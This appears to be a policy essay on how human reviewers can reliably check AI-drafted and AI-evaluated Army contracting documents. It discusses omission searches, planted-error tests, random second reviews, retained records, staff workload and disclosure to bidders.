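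The main drawback is that evaluators still have to read the bids, so the AI saves them little or no reading time. For a drafting task, a specialist could spend five minutes listing what a repair-shop work statement must cover before opening the AI's draft. If waste oil is on the list but not in the draft, the gap is easy to see. Dated notes would also help in a protest like the White Sands one, where the court had to infer whether the AI reports came before the board's final evaluation.

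### A separate search for omissions

Most reviewers start with the draft and look for support in the sources. To find omissions, a reviewer instead starts with the bid, the regulations or a checklist and looks for each important item in the draft.

Kambhamettu and colleagues' software can help reviewers find what a summary leaves out. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers, so the omitted passages stay unhighlighted. A long bid would have many of these, most of them unimportant, but the offer of free night shifts on page 212 would be one of them. The researchers did not measure how many omissions people found this way.

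For clauses, the search can follow a short checklist, provided somebody keeps it up to date with the regulations. There is little evidence on how much a checklist helps. In the default-judgment trial, both groups had the same list of requirements, so the trial couldn't measure the list's effect.

Ideally, someone who has not read the draft would do the search. The search may take ten minutes for a simple purchase and most of a day for a large bid.

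### Planted errors

An office can measure its reviewers' detection rate by putting known errors into copies of documents and counting how many the reviewers find. It can plant false statements and delete required content, then report the detection rate for each. The results show which checks need to change, though the test does not correct any real contracts.

Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The comparison with contracting is loose, because a screener checks many bags in a shift for a small set of visible threats, while a contract specialist may review only a few long documents a week and could recognise the test.

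In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often seemed to recognise a bad AI rating. An office should therefore count the corrections reviewers make as well as the errors they notice. Rating a lesson takes more judgment than checking a quantity, so the 44% may not apply to quantity checks.

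Planted errors are useful only if they are hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors spread across ten research papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them easily. Harder ones required deleting text, including a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Similarly, deleting the section on waste oil from the repair-shop contract would test a reviewer better than misspelling the name of the base.

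Testing reviewers with planted errors shows only how well they catch those kinds of error, and small tests are imprecise. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Someone also has to prepare the test documents and make sure no planted error reaches a real contract.

Asking reviewers how confident they feel is easier but unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people supervising an AI that wrote software. They felt confident even as they missed defects, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal those defects.

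### Random second reviews

In a random second review, another person checks a sample of approved documents against the sources without seeing the first reviewer's notes. This can catch both kinds of error in real work. If the second reviewer also gets the AI's uncorrected draft, the office can estimate how many errors neither person found.

Suppose the original reviewer found 6 errors in a draft and the second reviewer finds 5, of which 3 are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the original reviewer's errors. If that is also their detection rate for all errors, their 5 finds imply a total of 10:

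6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

Together they found 8 different errors, so about 2 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to miss the same errors, which is likely for omissions.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) gives some idea of how to choose the sample. It simulates AI review of US food-assistance cases, alone and combined with ordinary review of cases the AI has not flagged. When the AI detected fewer errors than the main scenario assumed, 17 jurisdictions met the target with AI review alone and 25 met it with the combination. But a flagged case got no further review if the person handling it failed to correct the error. A contracting office should therefore sample from all its documents, including those that reviewers have already corrected. The simulation depends on assumed rates and covers benefit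 cases, so its numbers are weak evidence about contracts.

Reviewing one document in ten a second time adds about a tenth to the total checking time if the second review takes as long as the first. Showing that serious errors are rare takes many more reviews. An office would need to review about 300 documents and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its documents are faulty, according to a formula that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts. A large command could review that many over a year, but a small office probably couldn't.

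### Retained prompts and outputs

Saving the prompt, the output, the model's version and the reviewer's changes lets someone trace an error of either kind, though it does not correct the error. It also gives a second reviewer the uncorrected draft they need. In the White Sands case, the court could compare the AI reports with the official evaluations only because the reports had survived.

In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, Smalley proposes testing whether an agency could, without warning, produce a record of what happened in a decision made six months ago. Smalley works for Seekr, which sells AI to defence customers, so he has an interest in agencies buying better systems. The test is still reasonable, and an office could try it this week on an old contract.

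Staff time costs more than storage when keeping AI records, because someone must decide who may see the files, protect bidders' trade secrets and search the files when a court or a journalist asks for them. The Army already tells system owners to keep these records, but a large archive is of little use if nobody can match an AI output to the document it influenced.

### Reviewers need time and practice

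At a meeting in April 2026, Army procurement leaders discussed how the Deferred Resignation Program, which paid federal employees for a period if they agreed to leave, had affected their contracting staff of more than 8,000. McCreary and Stock do not say how many left. The Army also does not appear to publish how many documents each contracting reviewer handles, so outsiders can't calculate whether the remaining staff have time for these measures.

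Faster drafting could add to human reviewers' workload. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example from academic publishing. Submissions to a large AI conference rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32%. The average load per chair grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. An Army office could have the same problem if AI doubled its output of draft contracts, because the office can't quickly appoint more contracting officers.

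Military lawyers have been sent to other work. In August 2025 the Secretary of Defense authorised up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges, according to West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a report for the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The number who went may be lower. Dozens more reportedly went to federal prosecutors' offices, and one of them told a judge he had been assigned nearly 130 cases in a month. In a 160-hour month, that would leave about 74 minutes for each case, including any time in court.

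He was not reviewing contracts, so this is only a warning about what overload can look like. The effect on contract review may also be limited, because civilian lawyers already do much of it and the March 2026 memorandum recommended giving them more of it.

Capacity also depends on skill, which can fade. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a type of precancerous growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients might explain some of the fall. Nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status. A contracting office could likewise have each specialist occasionally write a work statement without AI, though this would take up some of the time that AI saves.

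### Does thorough checking use up the time saved?

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that in legal practice, the time spent checking AI output often cancels out most of the benefit of using it. Above the Law quotes the paper's conclusion that AI's net value "will often be negligible" and gives the example of an AI that does ten hours of legal research and returns 25 citations, after which a lawyer spends eight hours or more confirming that each case exists and supports the point.

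Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so checking is not a new burden, and that a decent first draft saves meaningful time.

Lijo's figures support part of each argument. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. Counting the time an expert needed to review GPT-5's output and redo what failed, the speedup was only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Newer models may need fewer corrections, but even a perfect draft takes time to review. On GDPval's figures, review time alone would have limited GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup.

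In contracting, what would make the human check more reliable depends on the purchase. All the figures in this table are invented. The routine purchase is an $80,000 order for workshop tools. In the large competition, five board members each read three 200-page bids at three minutes a page.

| Staff hours | Routine purchase, by hand | Routine purchase, with AI | Large competition, by hand | Large competition, with AI |
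|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the requirement or bids | 1 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Writing | 9 | 1.5 | 90 | 30 |
| Checking statements against sources | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Searching for omissions | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Second reviews, averaged over all purchases | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 15 |
| Keeping AI records | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **11** | **5.5** | **250** | **245** |

AI halves the time for the routine purchase because most of the work is writing. It saves only 2% of the time in the large competition, where most of the work is reading. Even if the AI wrote everything instantly, the competition would still take 215 hours.

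The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since the documents written without it get no omission search or second review. With both checks, the competition would take 280 hours without AI, and AI would save 35 of them. Some of the checking time therefore improves the documents rather than making up for the AI's weaknesses.

The board could save far more time by spending 20 hours reading AI summaries instead of 150 hours reading the bids, and by skipping the omission search and second reviews. This would cut the total from 245 hours to 85. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. If the shortcut let through four more errors, it would save 40 hours per error, and would be worthwhile only if the average error took less than that to fix. Most errors might, but one that led to a successful protest could take much longer.

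### Telling bidders about AI

Bidders could serve as another check if they knew an AI tool had assessed their proposals. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that solicitations should say whether and where the agency will use AI. He also wants agencies to explain how people validated the results.

Chvotkin distinguishes between AI that checks whether a bid complies with the instructions and AI that helps evaluate it. A company that knows software will check compliance might take more care with headings and file names. A company that knows AI will summarise its bid might state an important offer plainly instead of leaving it in a chart. He doubts that telling bidders about the AI would change their proposals much, but it would help a losing bidder question a faulty evaluation.

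Agencies have said little publicly about why they limit disclosure. The closest they have come to an explanation is the Army's claim in the White Sands case that the AI reports were unusable and played no part in the decision, as reported in National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*. That could justify withholding the results of a failed test, but it is less convincing when the people judging the bids have received the reports.

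Agencies could have other reasons not to disclose the AI tool and its instructions. A bidder who knew them might write for the software, or even hide text in a proposal to influence it. Disclosure might also lead to more protests and records requests, which would take time from the staff who have to check the AI's work. Smalley expects suspected AI errors could bring a surge of such requests. However, the White Sands ruling gives agencies some protection, since a bidder needs to show more than the use of AI to win a protest.

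These concerns justify keeping a tool's detailed instructions confidential during a competition. They are much weaker reasons for hiding whether an agency uses AI and at what stage. The agency could disclose both in the solicitation, then tell each bidder in the debriefing whether evaluators received an AI report on its proposal. If the bidder protested, its lawyers could see the report under the same protective order that already covers rivals' bids.
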